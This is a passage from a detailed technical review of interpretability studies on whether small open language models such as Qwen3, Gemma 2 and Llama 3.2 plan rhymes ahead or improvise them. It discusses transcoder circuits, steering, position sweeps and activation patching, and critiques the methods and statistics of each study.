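3. About halfway through that line, features that mark an approaching line end become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where the end-of-line features are.
4. Attention brings the rhyme sound into the second line. Similar sound features become active there and stay active until the model writes "laid".
5. End-of-line features then lead the model to write a full stop and a line break.

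The transcoders show that Qwen3 represents the "-ayed" sound with separate features for the vowel and the final "d", so the single label "-ayed" is a simplification. These features respond to word fragments with various spellings.

This looks more like a late lookup of the rhyme than an early choice. Qwen3's circuit has no feature for "laid" at the start of the second line, and the model uses the first line's sound only when the second line is well under way. In Claude, by contrast, features for the word "rabbit" were active on the newline before the second line began.

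A model that looks up the rhyme sound halfway through a six-word line is still not strictly improvising, because it has the sound a few words before the rhyme and the sound could influence those words. The two attention heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B also mattered mostly late in the line.

The circuit also fits the patching results of Ma and Rui and would explain why the newline had so little influence in Qwen3 14B.

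Hanna and Ameisen describe this pattern as the circuit that emerges in larger models, but they read the graphs by eye and don't report how many of the traced couplets followed it. It would be useful to trace the same couplets in Gemma 3 27B, where the newline does take over carrying the rhyme information. The 2026 PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to that size.

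### Testing the circuit

To test the circuit, the researchers first defined its features by simple rules. An *end-of-line feature* is one for which at least seven of its ten strongest activations come immediately before a token containing a line break. For a *near-end-of-line feature*, at least seven come two to four tokens before one. They then multiplied the activations of these features and let the models write:

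| Features | Where changed | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line | Early in the second line and onwards | 5 | The line ended early |
| End-of-line | After the finished couplet | −5 | The line ran on |
| End-of-line | End of the first line | −5 | Under 20% of lines rhymed |
| Near-end-of-line | Early in the second line and onwards | 5 | The rhyme came more than two tokens early |
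| Near-end-of-line | Throughout the second line | −5 | Under 20% of lines rhymed |

The rhyming results hold for the models larger than 0.6B. The researchers used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed, so the starting rhyme rate was 100%.

In the fourth result, strengthening the near-end-of-line features made the models rhyme sooner, even though it added no information about the sound. Some models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The timing of the rhyme therefore seems to depend on a signal that the line is about to end.

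The drops in rhyming are harder to interpret, because a model without its near-end-of-line features might fail to rhyme only because it writes a line of the wrong length or stops treating the text as verse. The researchers saw no loss of fluency when they inspected the lines. They ran a control with random features for a simpler task but don't describe one for the couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen also ran a narrower test of the attention step. They suppressed the near-end-of-line features and found the five attention heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. Then, without suppressing the features, they redirected only those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the first token of the text, where it should have little effect. The rhyming rate fell well below 100% but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. These heads carry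 part of the rhyme information, and other heads or routes presumably carry the rest.

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, found a similar lookup in another model family. They asked Llama 3.2 1B for words that rhyme with a given word, and swapped the outputs of single attention heads between two prompts, one about "clean" and one about "track". The thirteenth head in layer 12 accounted for 0.48 of the full effect, and the next best head for 0.19. When the model must produce a rhyme, this thirteenth head attends to the given word and promotes tokens that sound like it.

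That task requires the model to rhyme immediately, so it has nothing to plan. The result shows that even a small model can retrieve a sound from an earlier word when it needs one, which is enough to rhyme a couplet without planning.

### Replacing one rhyme sound with another

If the sound features at the end of the first line control the rhyme, replacing them should change it. To find these features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked at the ten tokens that activate each feature most. They counted a feature as a sound feature if all ten tokens were shorter than five characters, no token appeared more than five times, and at least seven started with the same vowel or ended with the same consonant. Most of the features this rule finds represent sounds, but it misses many other sound features.

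For each couplet, they then picked a random second couplet with a different rhyme and set the activations at the end of the first line to

$$a'_k = \begin{cases} -3\,a_k & \text{for features of the original rhyme} \\ \phantom{-}7\,a_k^{\text{new}} & \text{for features of the new rhyme} \end{cases}$$

where $a_k$ is a feature's activation in the original couplet and $a_k^{\text{new}}$ its activation in the second one. They found the factors −3 and 7 by trial and error.

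In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the steered lines rhymed with the new sound, and up to 60% matched at least its vowel. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line determined a word several tokens later. This fits their definition, but the representation encodes the sound of a word already in the text. Changing it may amount to editing the cue that the model later looks up, as with Maar and colleagues' steering at the same position.

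They compare the 40% with the models' normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which makes the intervention look about two-thirds as effective as a real first line. That comparison is somewhat generous, because they intervened only on couplets the model had rhymed correctly, where the normal rate is 100%. But 100% would be too strict a standard, because the new sound came from an unrelated couplet and may have been hard to fit to the subject.

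The intervention also uses large factors. Moving a feature from $a_k$ to $-3a_k$ subtracts four times its usual contribution, and the new features are set to seven times their activation in their own couplet. The intervention may need factors this large to make up for the sound features that the rule misses, but they make the result weaker evidence of how much influence the modified features normally have.

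Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. The researchers counted how many tokens a steered line shared with the original before the two diverged, and did the same for unsteered lines sampled at random from the model's predictions. Steered lines diverged earlier than the sampled ones in the 8B and 14B models, even when the model took the most likely token at every step, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

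This seems at odds with a circuit that retrieves the sound only halfway through the line. One explanation is that features at seven times their usual strength affect words they normally wouldn't. Random sampling can't rule this out, because it doesn't show what an equally strong but irrelevant change to the activations would do. Even if the effect is real, a line can change early without becoming better suited to its new rhyme.

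### Does the steered line suit its new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning addresses that problem. They took the original and the steered second line, removed the last word from each, and had the model supply a new one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered words prepare for that rhyme, the model should find it more often after them than after the original words. The quantity of interest is

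$$B = \Pr(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{steered words}) - \Pr(\text{new rhyme} \mid \text{original words})$$

with steering switched on in both cases. They found almost no difference. The 8B and 14B models leaned slightly in the direction that planning predicts, but the effect was small. If the test used the same couplets as the graphs, at most 100 per model, it could easily miss a real difference of a few percentage points.

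The model had written the original words for a different rhyme, but it still switched to the new sound at the last word about as often as when it had written the whole line under steering. Late lookup predicts this result. The larger models succeeded only about 40% of the time, so there was plenty of room for better-suited words to raise the rate.

Hanna and Ameisen also switched the steering off and counted how often the model returned to the *original* rhyme. It did so in nearly 100% of cases after the original words and about 60% after the steered ones. As they point out, the first figure was almost certain to be high, because they had kept only couplets where the model had already chosen a rhyming word after exactly those words. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the steered words made the old rhyme harder to use.

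The 60% figure may be more informative. Lines written under steering towards one sound could still end on a different sound about as often as Qwen3 14B normally rhymes. Steering probably changed some of those lines little or not at all, which would raise the figure. Still, if the words in the steered lines led strongly towards the new sound, it should have been harder to end on the old one.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen3 models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets. The result applies to lines written under a strong intervention, and many of the imposed rhymes were unrelated to the subject. A model might prepare for a rhyme that suits the topic but not for a random one. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test gave a more favourable result for models of the same family.

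### Features for a particular word

In a minority of couplets, however, the Qwen3 14B graphs had features in the second line that promote a particular word instead of a sound. Hanna and Ameisen call them *say X features*. A "say night" feature, for example, was active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". These features are closer to Claude's "rabbit" features, but they appear near the end of the line rather than at the line break.

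To test whether such features also shape the words before X, the researchers studied them outside poetry. They took sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and cut them off after 5 to 15 tokens. The models then continued the sentences with the features set to three, five or seven times their original activations. For each model, the researchers tested the ten words with the most such features.

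One story began with a girl named Mia going for a walk. Without steering, the model wrote that she saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "say night" feature, it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases, the model added words that led up to the target word instead of inserting it abruptly.

An output counted as a success if it contained the word, was coherent up to that point, and adapted the preceding words to fit it. A Claude model judged coherence and agreed with the researchers on 80% of 100 examples. The researchers judged adaptation themselves, on a sample of the outputs that passed the other two checks. Larger models adapted more often, but even in Qwen3 14B only 10% of all outputs met all three conditions. Stronger steering sometimes made a model produce the word where it didn't fit,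 or repeat only that word.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that these features promote common phrases that end in a given word. That would be planning over two or three tokens, and a fixed phrase such as "in the night" requires very little planning. "In the" also barely narrows down the ending, since almost any noun could follow it. "Recurring dream" is a better example of planning because few other nouns would follow "recurring".

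### Planning over one or two tokens

The same models do plan when the distance is short. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model had to continue with "a" or "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", while Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for "accountant" were already active at "is". Setting such planning features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where a model had failed, while multiplying random features did not. The effects became much weaker when the researchers blocked the planning features' influence on later features, so the planning features work largely through later ones that promote the article.

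This result makes the negative finding for couplets more convincing because it shows that per-layer transcoders can reveal a planned word in Qwen3 when there is one. They could still miss a plan for a whole line if the model stored it in another form. The result also provides most of the paper's evidence that planning grows with model size. Jacopin says the study reproduced rhyme planning with cross-layer transcoders, but it used per-layer transcoders, and his description overstates the couplet result.

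Hanna and Ameisen suspect that training encourages models to plan for an article more than for a rhyme. The choice between "a" and "an" comes up constantly in ordinary text, while couplets are rare. Training on existing text also reduces the pressure to plan, because the model always continues from the correct earlier words, even if it would have predicted others. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own words and may lose the reward if it prepares a line badly.

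## Position sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with open cross-layer transcoders

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the planned words affected the rhyme only when the change was made at the newline. Jacopin repeated that position sweep on small open models with public cross-layer transcoders. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* reported the first results in April 2026, and Jacopin corrected them in July. In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* added more models and controls. In these models, the intervention worked at the end of the prompt, next to the word it changed, and had no effect at the newline.

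### Choosing features by the words they promote

Anthropic's researchers found the "rabbit" features by tracing an attribution graph back from the word Claude wrote. Jacopin started from the features' output vectors instead:

1. Compare the output vector of each of the 425,984 features in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Keep the features whose closest token is a complete English word, which left 287.
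2. Look up each word in the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary and take the sounds from its stressed vowel to the end.
3. Group the features whose words share an ending. This gave 35 rhyme groups with 98 words, including a group with "found", "round", "around" and "ground".

The same procedure gave only 12 groups with 28 words for Llama 3.2 1B.

This method finds features that directly promote a word, so it can miss a feature that affects the rhyme only by activating other features later in the network, as a plan might. It also discards features for word fragments. The sound features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3 respond mostly to fragments, so similar features in Gemma would probably not pass the first step.

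Jacopin says that no tool could compute attribution graphs for these transcoders on a consumer GPU. But a joint study by five organisations (introduced by Lindsey and colleagues in 2025) reports that the circuit-tracer library had added support for cross-layer transcoders. Users could also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without their own hardware. A graph-based search was therefore probably possible for Gemma 2 2B, at least for a few poems.

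### From "about" to "around"

Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when Jacopin gave it a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt opened with a rhyming couplet. The test poems therefore have four lines. In the main example, the first two lines rhyme "night" with "light", the third ends in "about", and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage", leaving the model to supply only the next word.

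Jacopin suppressed two features for "-out" words and injected one for "around", at one token position at a time. Intervening at the last position raised the probability of "around" to 0.457. At every other position, including the poem's three newlines, the probability stayed at about 5 in 100 million.

The prompt ends with a space token. These models usually encode a word together with the space before it, so this is unusual input and may lower the starting probability of ordinary words. That could inflate the ratio of about ten million to one, but it wouldn't explain a final probability of 0.457.

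### Why the spike doesn't show an advance choice

A model scores each possible next word by comparing the final vector at the last position with a vector $\mathbf{u}_w$ for that word. If the intervention adds a feature's output vector $\mathbf{d}$ there with strength $s$, the score of word $w$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta_w \approx \frac{s\,\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{d}}{r}$$

where $r$ is the scaling factor of the final normalisation step. (The formula ignores how later layers respond.) Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B use the same vectors to encode words and to score them. Jacopin chose features whose output vectors resemble a word's embedding, which also tends to make $\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{d}$ large. Injecting the "around" feature just before the next word therefore raises the score of "around" almost by construction.

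At any earlier position, the injected vector can affect the next word only if attention carries it forward, so we would expect a spike at the last token whether the model had planned its rhyme, was improvising or was writing prose. The injected word doesn't have to rhyme. "Around" shares only a vowel with "about", and the successful injections in other sweeps included "at", "that" and "can". Running the same sweep on ordinary sentences would be a useful control and would probably produce the same spike.

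The lack of any effect at the newline is more informative, since the last position can attend to it. But the sweep also had no effect at "about", the last word of the third line, whereas Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme from the last word of a line in all 23 of their models. They added a difference between average activations, while Jacopin's intervention adds a vector that promotes one word. The network may not use such a vector to decide what to rhyme with, so this may be the wrong kind of change for an early position. If so, a null result at the newline doesn't show that the newline holds no plan.

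### Seven combinations and 444 pairs

The September paper covers seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. For each one, Jacopin tried every token position at eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100. The table gives the probability of the injected word without the intervention and at the best setting:

| Model | Transcoder features | Rhyme in the prompt | Without intervention | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
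| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.482 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.853 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0091 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

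Only the first two probabilities are high enough to change the text in practice. The third is 33,860 times its starting value, but the model would write the injected word less than 1% of the time. In six of the seven combinations, the probability peaks at the final token. In the seventh, Qwen3 0.6B with the larger transcoder and the "-ation" prompt, it peaks one token earlier.

Jacopin also reanalysed 444 sweeps from the first study, each of which paired one poem with one injected word. The sweeps used three transcoders, including a second one for Gemma with 2.5 million features. Jacopin counted an effect as detectable if the highest probability in the sweep was more than ten times the median. All 247 detectable effects peaked at the final token. In 29 of the remaining sweeps, the highest probability was at a newline, but it was never more than 2.6 times the median, which looks like noise.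 The injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in only 28 of the 444 sweeps.

The 247 sweeps come from only four poems per transcoder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across 247 independent sweeps would be. Jacopin calculates that if every position were equally likely, the chance of all seven peaks in the table falling on the last two tokens would be about 3 in 100 million. That rules out random placement, but a peak at the end is expected anyway because of the direct path to the output.

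### Random features and random weights

A reviewer of an earlier version raised the same concern about the direct path. To test it, Jacopin replaced the injected feature in the first three combinations in the table with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random directions of the same length.

The random features showed the same pattern, but their effects were much smaller. At the final token, they raised the probability of their own top word in 10 of 10 cases for Gemma, 9 of 10 for Llama and 6 of 10 for Qwen3. The highest probability any of them produced for its own word was about 4 in a million in Gemma and 0.003 in Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the chosen features. In Qwen3, the chosen feature's effect was only four times that of the best random one.

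So the position of the spike is not specific to rhyme. The size of the effect depends on the chosen feature, but that may be because Jacopin selected it for pointing strongly at one word. A better control would use features that pass the same selection but point at unrelated words.

Jacopin also ran the sweep on versions of Gemma with random or shuffled weights. The largest ratio was 3.5 with random weights and 99 with shuffled weights, compared with almost ten million in the trained model. The effect therefore depends on training, but any trained network that predicts words from its last position might show it.

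The effect of a last-layer feature has to peak at the final token, because no later attention can bring in information from earlier positions. Jacopin therefore also injected a feature from layer 16 of Gemma's 26 layers, which is followed by nine more layers with attention. Its effect was still concentrated at the final token, although the probability reached only 0.00036.

### Looking for the rhyme among active features

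The sweeps tested only a few chosen features at the newline, so Jacopin also examined all the features active there. A feature counted as anticipating the rhyme if at least two of the 20 words it promoted most belonged to the right rhyme group, or if its output vector was close enough to the expected word. Jacopin compared the share of such features at the three newlines with their share at two mid-line positions.

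Features that met the criterion weren't concentrated at the newlines in any of the seven combinations. In Gemma, none of the active features at the newlines met it, compared with 0.28% at the control positions. In Llama, 1.02% met it at the newlines and 2.06% at the control positions. The transcoders for these two models have only 179 to 390 active features per position, so the difference in Gemma is only one or two features. These results can't show that the newline holds less rhyme information than other positions.

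Jacopin used one poem per combination and again judged features by the words they directly promote. A more sensitive search would run the model on poems that differ only in the last word of a line and look for features whose activity at the newline changes with the rhyme. This could find a feature that represents a rhyme sound even if its output vector didn't resemble any rhyming word. Maar and colleagues' "-ight" feature in the larger Gemma 2 9B is active at the newline where a rhyme is due, so it makes sense to look for a similar feature in the 2B model.

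In the same data, the features that Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the final token in all seven combinations. Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ only adds its output vector with a minus sign, which pushes the model away from "-out" words without removing any existing activation. In the Claude experiment, by contrast, the "rabbit" feature was active at the newline before the researchers suppressed it, so they could test whether the model was using it.

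One of Jacopin's combinations, Qwen3 1.7B with the "-ation" prompt, comes closer to that test. Two of the suppressed features were weakly active at newlines. Suppressing them and injecting another word there did not change the injected word's probability at any strength.

### How much depends on the transcoder and the chosen feature

The size of the effect varies enormously between transcoders, and Jacopin concludes that it depends on the transcoder and not the model. Most of the comparisons can't show which is responsible, because the Gemma and Llama transcoders come from one developer and the Qwen3 transcoders from another. In the table, only Qwen3 0.6B with the "-ation" prompt has results for two transcoders. Its highest probability was 0.0091 with the smaller one and 0.0000015 with the larger one, which supports Jacopin's conclusion. But Gemma's two transcoders did about equally well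 in the earlier sweeps, where the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 in 9 of 136 pairs with the smaller one and in 16 of 264 with the larger.

The choice of feature can matter just as much. With the smaller transcoder, injecting the top feature of a rhyme group raised the probability of the target word, "myself", by a factor of 3.5, while injecting the feature closest to that word raised it by a factor of 33,860. For the "-teen" prompts, the broader rhyme-group feature worked better, so there isn't a simple rule for picking one.

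The best strength also ranged from 1 to 25. In Qwen3 0.6B with the "-teen" prompt, every increase above 1 weakened the effect. Injection without suppression kept 96% of the effect in one combination but only about 7% in another. A result from one hand-picked feature at one strength may therefore be weak evidence about the model. That includes the published Claude sweep, whose strength isn't reported.

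Jacopin also tried per-layer transcoders, and the results depended on the rule for ranking features. In Llama, the per-layer transcoders raised the target's probability by 0.986, while the cross-layer transcoders at first seemed to have no effect. After Jacopin changed the ranking rule, the cross-layer transcoders raised the probability by about 0.9. In Gemma, automatic ranking failed with both kinds of transcoder, although hand-picked features had worked.

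### What the first version got wrong

The April paper called the final prompt token "the planning site" and presented the spike as a replication of Anthropic's finding. In the July revision, Jacopin says the name was wrong, because Anthropic's planning site is the newline, which has no effect in these models. The finding replicates only in the sense that just one position matters.

The code for detecting active features also had an error. It read the residual stream after the MLP, but the transcoders take the vector that goes into the MLP. With the wrong input, three rhyme features appeared active at Gemma's final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. When Jacopin read the right point, all three were exactly zero. To find out which point was right, Jacopin checked how well the transcoder reproduced the MLP's output. At layer 25, the correct input gave a cosine similarity of 0.945, while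 the wrong input gave a worse reconstruction than predicting zero. The error doesn't affect the steering results, because steering uses only the features' output vectors.

An appendix in the revised paper still says that the share of sweeps that peak at the final token, 62% to 85%, matches Anthropic's figure of about 70%. But Anthropic's figure is the share of lines that ended in the injected word, so the two numbers measure different things.

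The paper's account of attention has a similar problem. Jacopin looked for heads whose attention from the final token to the "planning site" changed under the intervention. Attention in the strongest, head 5 in layer 21, fell from 0.316 to 0.270. But the "planning site" in this test is apparently the word "about", where the sweep had shown that the same intervention doesn't change the next word. The head may respond to the injected features, but that doesn't show that it carries a choice of rhyme.

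Jacopin's term *prolepsis* refers to an early commitment that no later layer corrects. To test for it, Jacopin injected "around" at layers 22 to 25 and a competing feature for "back" at layers 23 to 25. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and "back" stayed near zero. But the intervention kept adding "around" at all four layers, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have kept an early commitment of its own.

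### The six methods that found no planning

Before settling on this way of choosing features, Jacopin tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, and none produced the target word. Jacopin describes them as not using cross-layer transcoders, but four of the six select features from one and inject them. These four choose features by how active they are, by how closely their output vectors match the target word, or by both, and one applies them across several layers. Their failure is better evidence about how to choose features than about whether a transcoder is necessary.

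The other two methods were contrastive steering and activation patching. Jacopin patched the final token with activations from a poem that should produce the target word. This lowered the score of the model's original choice by 9.7 units, but the target didn't become the most likely word. Since the patch affected the prediction, its failure to produce the target word isn't evidence that a plan is invisible in the residual stream.

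Jacopin attributes the failures to counting a success only when the target became the most likely word and to not suppressing the competing rhyme. The first reason is convincing, but the second explains less because most of the early Llama sweeps also worked without suppression.

Maar and colleagues steered models successfully without a transcoder, which is direct evidence against the claim that observing planning requires one. The July revision narrows that claim, but a passage in its discussion still begins "Planning requires CLTs to observe", which the evidence doesn't support.

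### Gemma 2 2B and the carrot couplet

Tools for making attribution graphs were public by 2025, but the early examples on small models mostly covered abilities other than rhyme planning. When Anthropic released the tools, it named multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations as behaviours it had already studied in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The joint study that Lindsey and colleagues introduced reports that many of the original findings replicated, but describes behaviours in small models as often "less 'exciting'" than those in Claude. Its open questions include how models represent plans and how rich those plans can be.

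Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) provide a direct comparison with Claude in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They traced this line with features from sparse autoencoders on the MLP outputs, whereas Anthropic used transcoder graphs.

Their definition of planning has two criteria. The first, *future-token encoding*, requires a feature to promote a later word $y_m$. The score for $y_m$ must be among the $K$ highest entries of $W_U\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's output vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into word scores.

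The second, *precursor influence*, tests whether the model uses the feature. While the model is predicting an earlier token $y_n$, the researchers subtract the feature's direction at one layer and position,

$$\mathbf{h} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{h} - \alpha\mathbf{d}$$

and let the model continue. Three things must happen: $y_n$ changes, at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ changes, and $y_m$ disappears from the output. If the feature matters only just before $y_m$, they call it improvisation.

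Testing every feature at every layer and position would take about 42 million runs for a 100-token prompt (the paper gives 4.2 million). The researchers therefore first look for a set of 20,000 to 30,000 features and positions that together recover at least 60% of the model's prediction. They keep those that promote a later word and steer them in groups of about 50. If a group passes, they work backwards to find where the plan begins.

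Nothing in the couplet passed both criteria. In the circuit for "habit", one set of features responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words. Nainani and colleagues' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised the rhyme by combining sound and theme at the end. The line fits this reading, since "crunchy" suits a carrot but hardly leads up to "habit".

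The method can detect planning in Gemma, which makes the negative result for the couplet more credible, although that result comes from a single poem. Nainani and colleagues also ran the method on 60 programming tasks that Gemma had solved, and identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, Gemma had to sort a list by the second value of each entry. When they suppressed features for the later "1", Gemma closed the bracket early instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule.

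The criteria also exclude some kinds of planning. When $y_m$ comes immediately after $y_n$, there are no tokens between them, so the second requirement of precursor influence can't hold. A plan for "habit" that affected only "crunchy" would therefore fail the criteria, and so would choosing "an" because "accountant" comes next. The paper nevertheless says that its criteria work at any distance.

A plan for a rhyme sound could also fail the first criterion if the feature doesn't put the exact word "habit" among its top choices. The autoencoders cover only MLP outputs, so they may miss rhyme information that attention copies from the first line without an MLP changing it. Nainani and colleagues found no plan for the word "habit", but Gemma could still have used the sound of "grab it" before the end of the line.

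## Steering and replacing the newline while small models write a whole line

Jacopin's position sweeps on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B used prompts that stop just before the rhyme word. An obvious objection is that this leaves the model nothing to plan, because the prompt already contains every word of the line except the last. Even a model that normally plans its rhymes at the newline might not use that plan when it didn't write the earlier words itself.

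In September 2026, Jacopin answered the objection with two experiments in which the model writes the whole fourth line of a poem. One uses transcoder features to steer the newline before that line. The other replaces the newline's activations without using features.

### Steering the newline

In the steering experiment, the prompt ends at the newline after the third line ("She wandered in the dark about," in the main Gemma poem). Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme at that newline, injected a feature for another word, and kept both changes in place while the model wrote.

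Jacopin tested four combinations of model and transcoder, using four poems for each of the two Gemma transcoders, three for Llama and one for Qwen3. Three random seeds per poem gave 36 runs. In each run, the model wrote 60 lines under each of four conditions (no intervention, suppression only, injection only, and both), for a total of 8,640 lines. An earlier version used one poem and 20 lines per condition, which was too few to distinguish a rate near zero from one just below 40%.

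The table compares lines written with no intervention and lines written with both suppression and injection. A line counts as redirected if its last word is in the same rhyme group as the injected word.

| Model and transcoder features | Injected word | Lines per condition | Steered lines that open with the word | Redirected endings, unsteered | Redirected endings, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
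| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 | around | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million | can | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 | that | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 16,000 per layer | myself | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With the smaller Gemma transcoder, injecting "around" made it the first word of nearly every line, although none of the unsteered lines began with it. The endings barely changed. A typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out.", still rhymes with "about".

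The newline is now the last token of the prompt, so the injected feature can directly affect the next word, as it could at the end of the prompt in the sweeps. That next word is now the first word of the line instead of the rhyme. In Qwen3, the injected word opened only one line in 180, so the steering barely affected even the next word, and we can conclude little from its lack of effect on the rhyme.

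The steering did not simply break the model. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the share of lines that used some word three or more times rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lines averaged 6.1 words instead of 7.4, and 188 of 720 still rhymed with the prompt, compared with 220 without steering.

Claude 3.5 Haiku responded very differently when Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at the newline. All of the lines they printed ended with "green", and none opened with it, so their feature was probably a different kind from Jacopin's. They had found it through an attribution graph, while Jacopin's selection favours features that are good at producing a word immediately.

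The strength of the injection may also have mattered. Jacopin used one strength per combination, 10 for the larger Gemma transcoder and 25 for the other three. An injection strong enough to determine the first word changes the line that follows, and a weaker one might have allowed an effect on the rhyme.

Jacopin also held the model's unsteered line fixed in each run, moved the intervention from token to token, and recorded the probability of the injected word at the end of the line. Steering at the newline had almost no effect in any of the 36 runs, and the probability always peaked when steering at a token within the line. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the median probability of "around" was 0.88 at the best position and 0.00007 at the newline.

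### Lines that repeat the injected word

The rise from 21 to 38 redirected endings in Gemma is at most weak evidence that steering moved the rhyme ($p = 0.03$), because the rhyme group of "around" includes "around" itself. The intervention puts that word into nearly every line, and a line that repeats it at the end counts as a success even if the model never aimed for a new rhyme. Of the 38 redirected endings with steering, 15 are "around", compared with 4 of the 21 without steering.

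Jacopin therefore recounted the lines under stricter rules. These are four of the six counts, each out of 720 lines:

| Rule for a redirected ending | No steering | Suppress and inject |
|---|---|---|
| Last word is in the "around" group | 21 | 38 |
| Same, but the last word is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Same group, with no "around" before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| Same group, with no "around" anywhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

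Jacopin had registered the first rule before the runs but devised the others after seeing the results, and labels the recount exploratory.

Under the strictest rule the apparent gain becomes a loss, from 17 lines to none. Jacopin concludes that steering removes the redirected endings that Gemma produces by itself, such as "Her father was nowhere to be found." That conclusion goes too far, because the rule excludes almost all of the steered lines before anyone looks at how they end. Since 703 of them contain "around", only 17 could qualify. Among the 715 unsteered lines without "around", 17 had a redirected ending. At the same rate, the expected number among the steered lines is

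$$17 \times \frac{17}{715} \approx 0.4$$

We would therefore expect to find none if steering had no effect on the rhyme. The reported $p$-value of about 0.00001 is for the difference between 0 of 720 and 17 of 720, which comes mostly from the excluded lines.

The second rule is the fairest because it removes lines that end by repeating "around" but keeps lines that open with "around" and end in a word such as "found", which could be real changes of rhyme. Under this rule the count goes from 17 to 23, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.42$). If anything, the rule still favours steering, because a model that has just written "around" may be more likely to use a word that sounds like it.

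So the recount removes the evidence for an effect but doesn't provide evidence of the opposite effect. The smallest effect the experiment could have detected depends on how often the target rhyme appears by chance. Jacopin calculates that redirected endings would have been distinguishable from the unsteered rate at 1.3% of lines with the larger Gemma transcoder, 1.7% in Llama and 5.0% in Qwen3. The threshold is 6.1% with the smaller Gemma transcoder because unsteered lines already end in the "around" group fairly often. All four thresholds are far below the 70% of lines that ended in the injected word in Claude.

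### Replacing the newline with one from another poem

A null result from steering can always mean that the experimenter chose the wrong feature. If Gemma stored a plan as a pattern across many features, or in a form the transcoder doesn't capture, injecting one feature for "around" might not affect it. Activation patching avoids this problem by replacing the whole vector at the newline with one that the model produced itself. Any rhyme information in that vector is transferred in whatever form the model uses, and the experimenter doesn't have to choose a feature or a steering strength.

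The two poems have to be nearly identical for this to work as a test. The newline is the last token of the prompt, so its vector reflects much of the poem. If the donor were an unrelated poem, the model might pick up its subject and end on one of its rhymes for that reason. Jacopin therefore used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the third line, which calls for a different rhyme in each. The patch replaced the newline's vector at all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B:

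$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{recipient}}_{\ell,\,\text{newline}} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{h}^{\text{donor}}_{\ell,\,\text{newline}}, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, 26$$

A second version replaced one layer at a time. Each condition has 1,260 lines, with 60 for each combination of the seven donor-recipient pairings and three seeds.

With the newline replaced at every layer, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without a patch ($p = 0.12$). With it replaced at a single layer, 10 did. The recipient's own rhyme was no less common with the patch, appearing in 384 patched lines and 357 unpatched ones.

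The two newline vectors were not simply the same. Their cosine similarity fell as low as 0.925, and for two vectors of equal length that corresponds to a distance of

$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.925)} \approx 0.39$$

times their length. The newline therefore carries information about which word ended the third line. This could be the word's meaning as well as its sound, and the similarity score doesn't separate the two.

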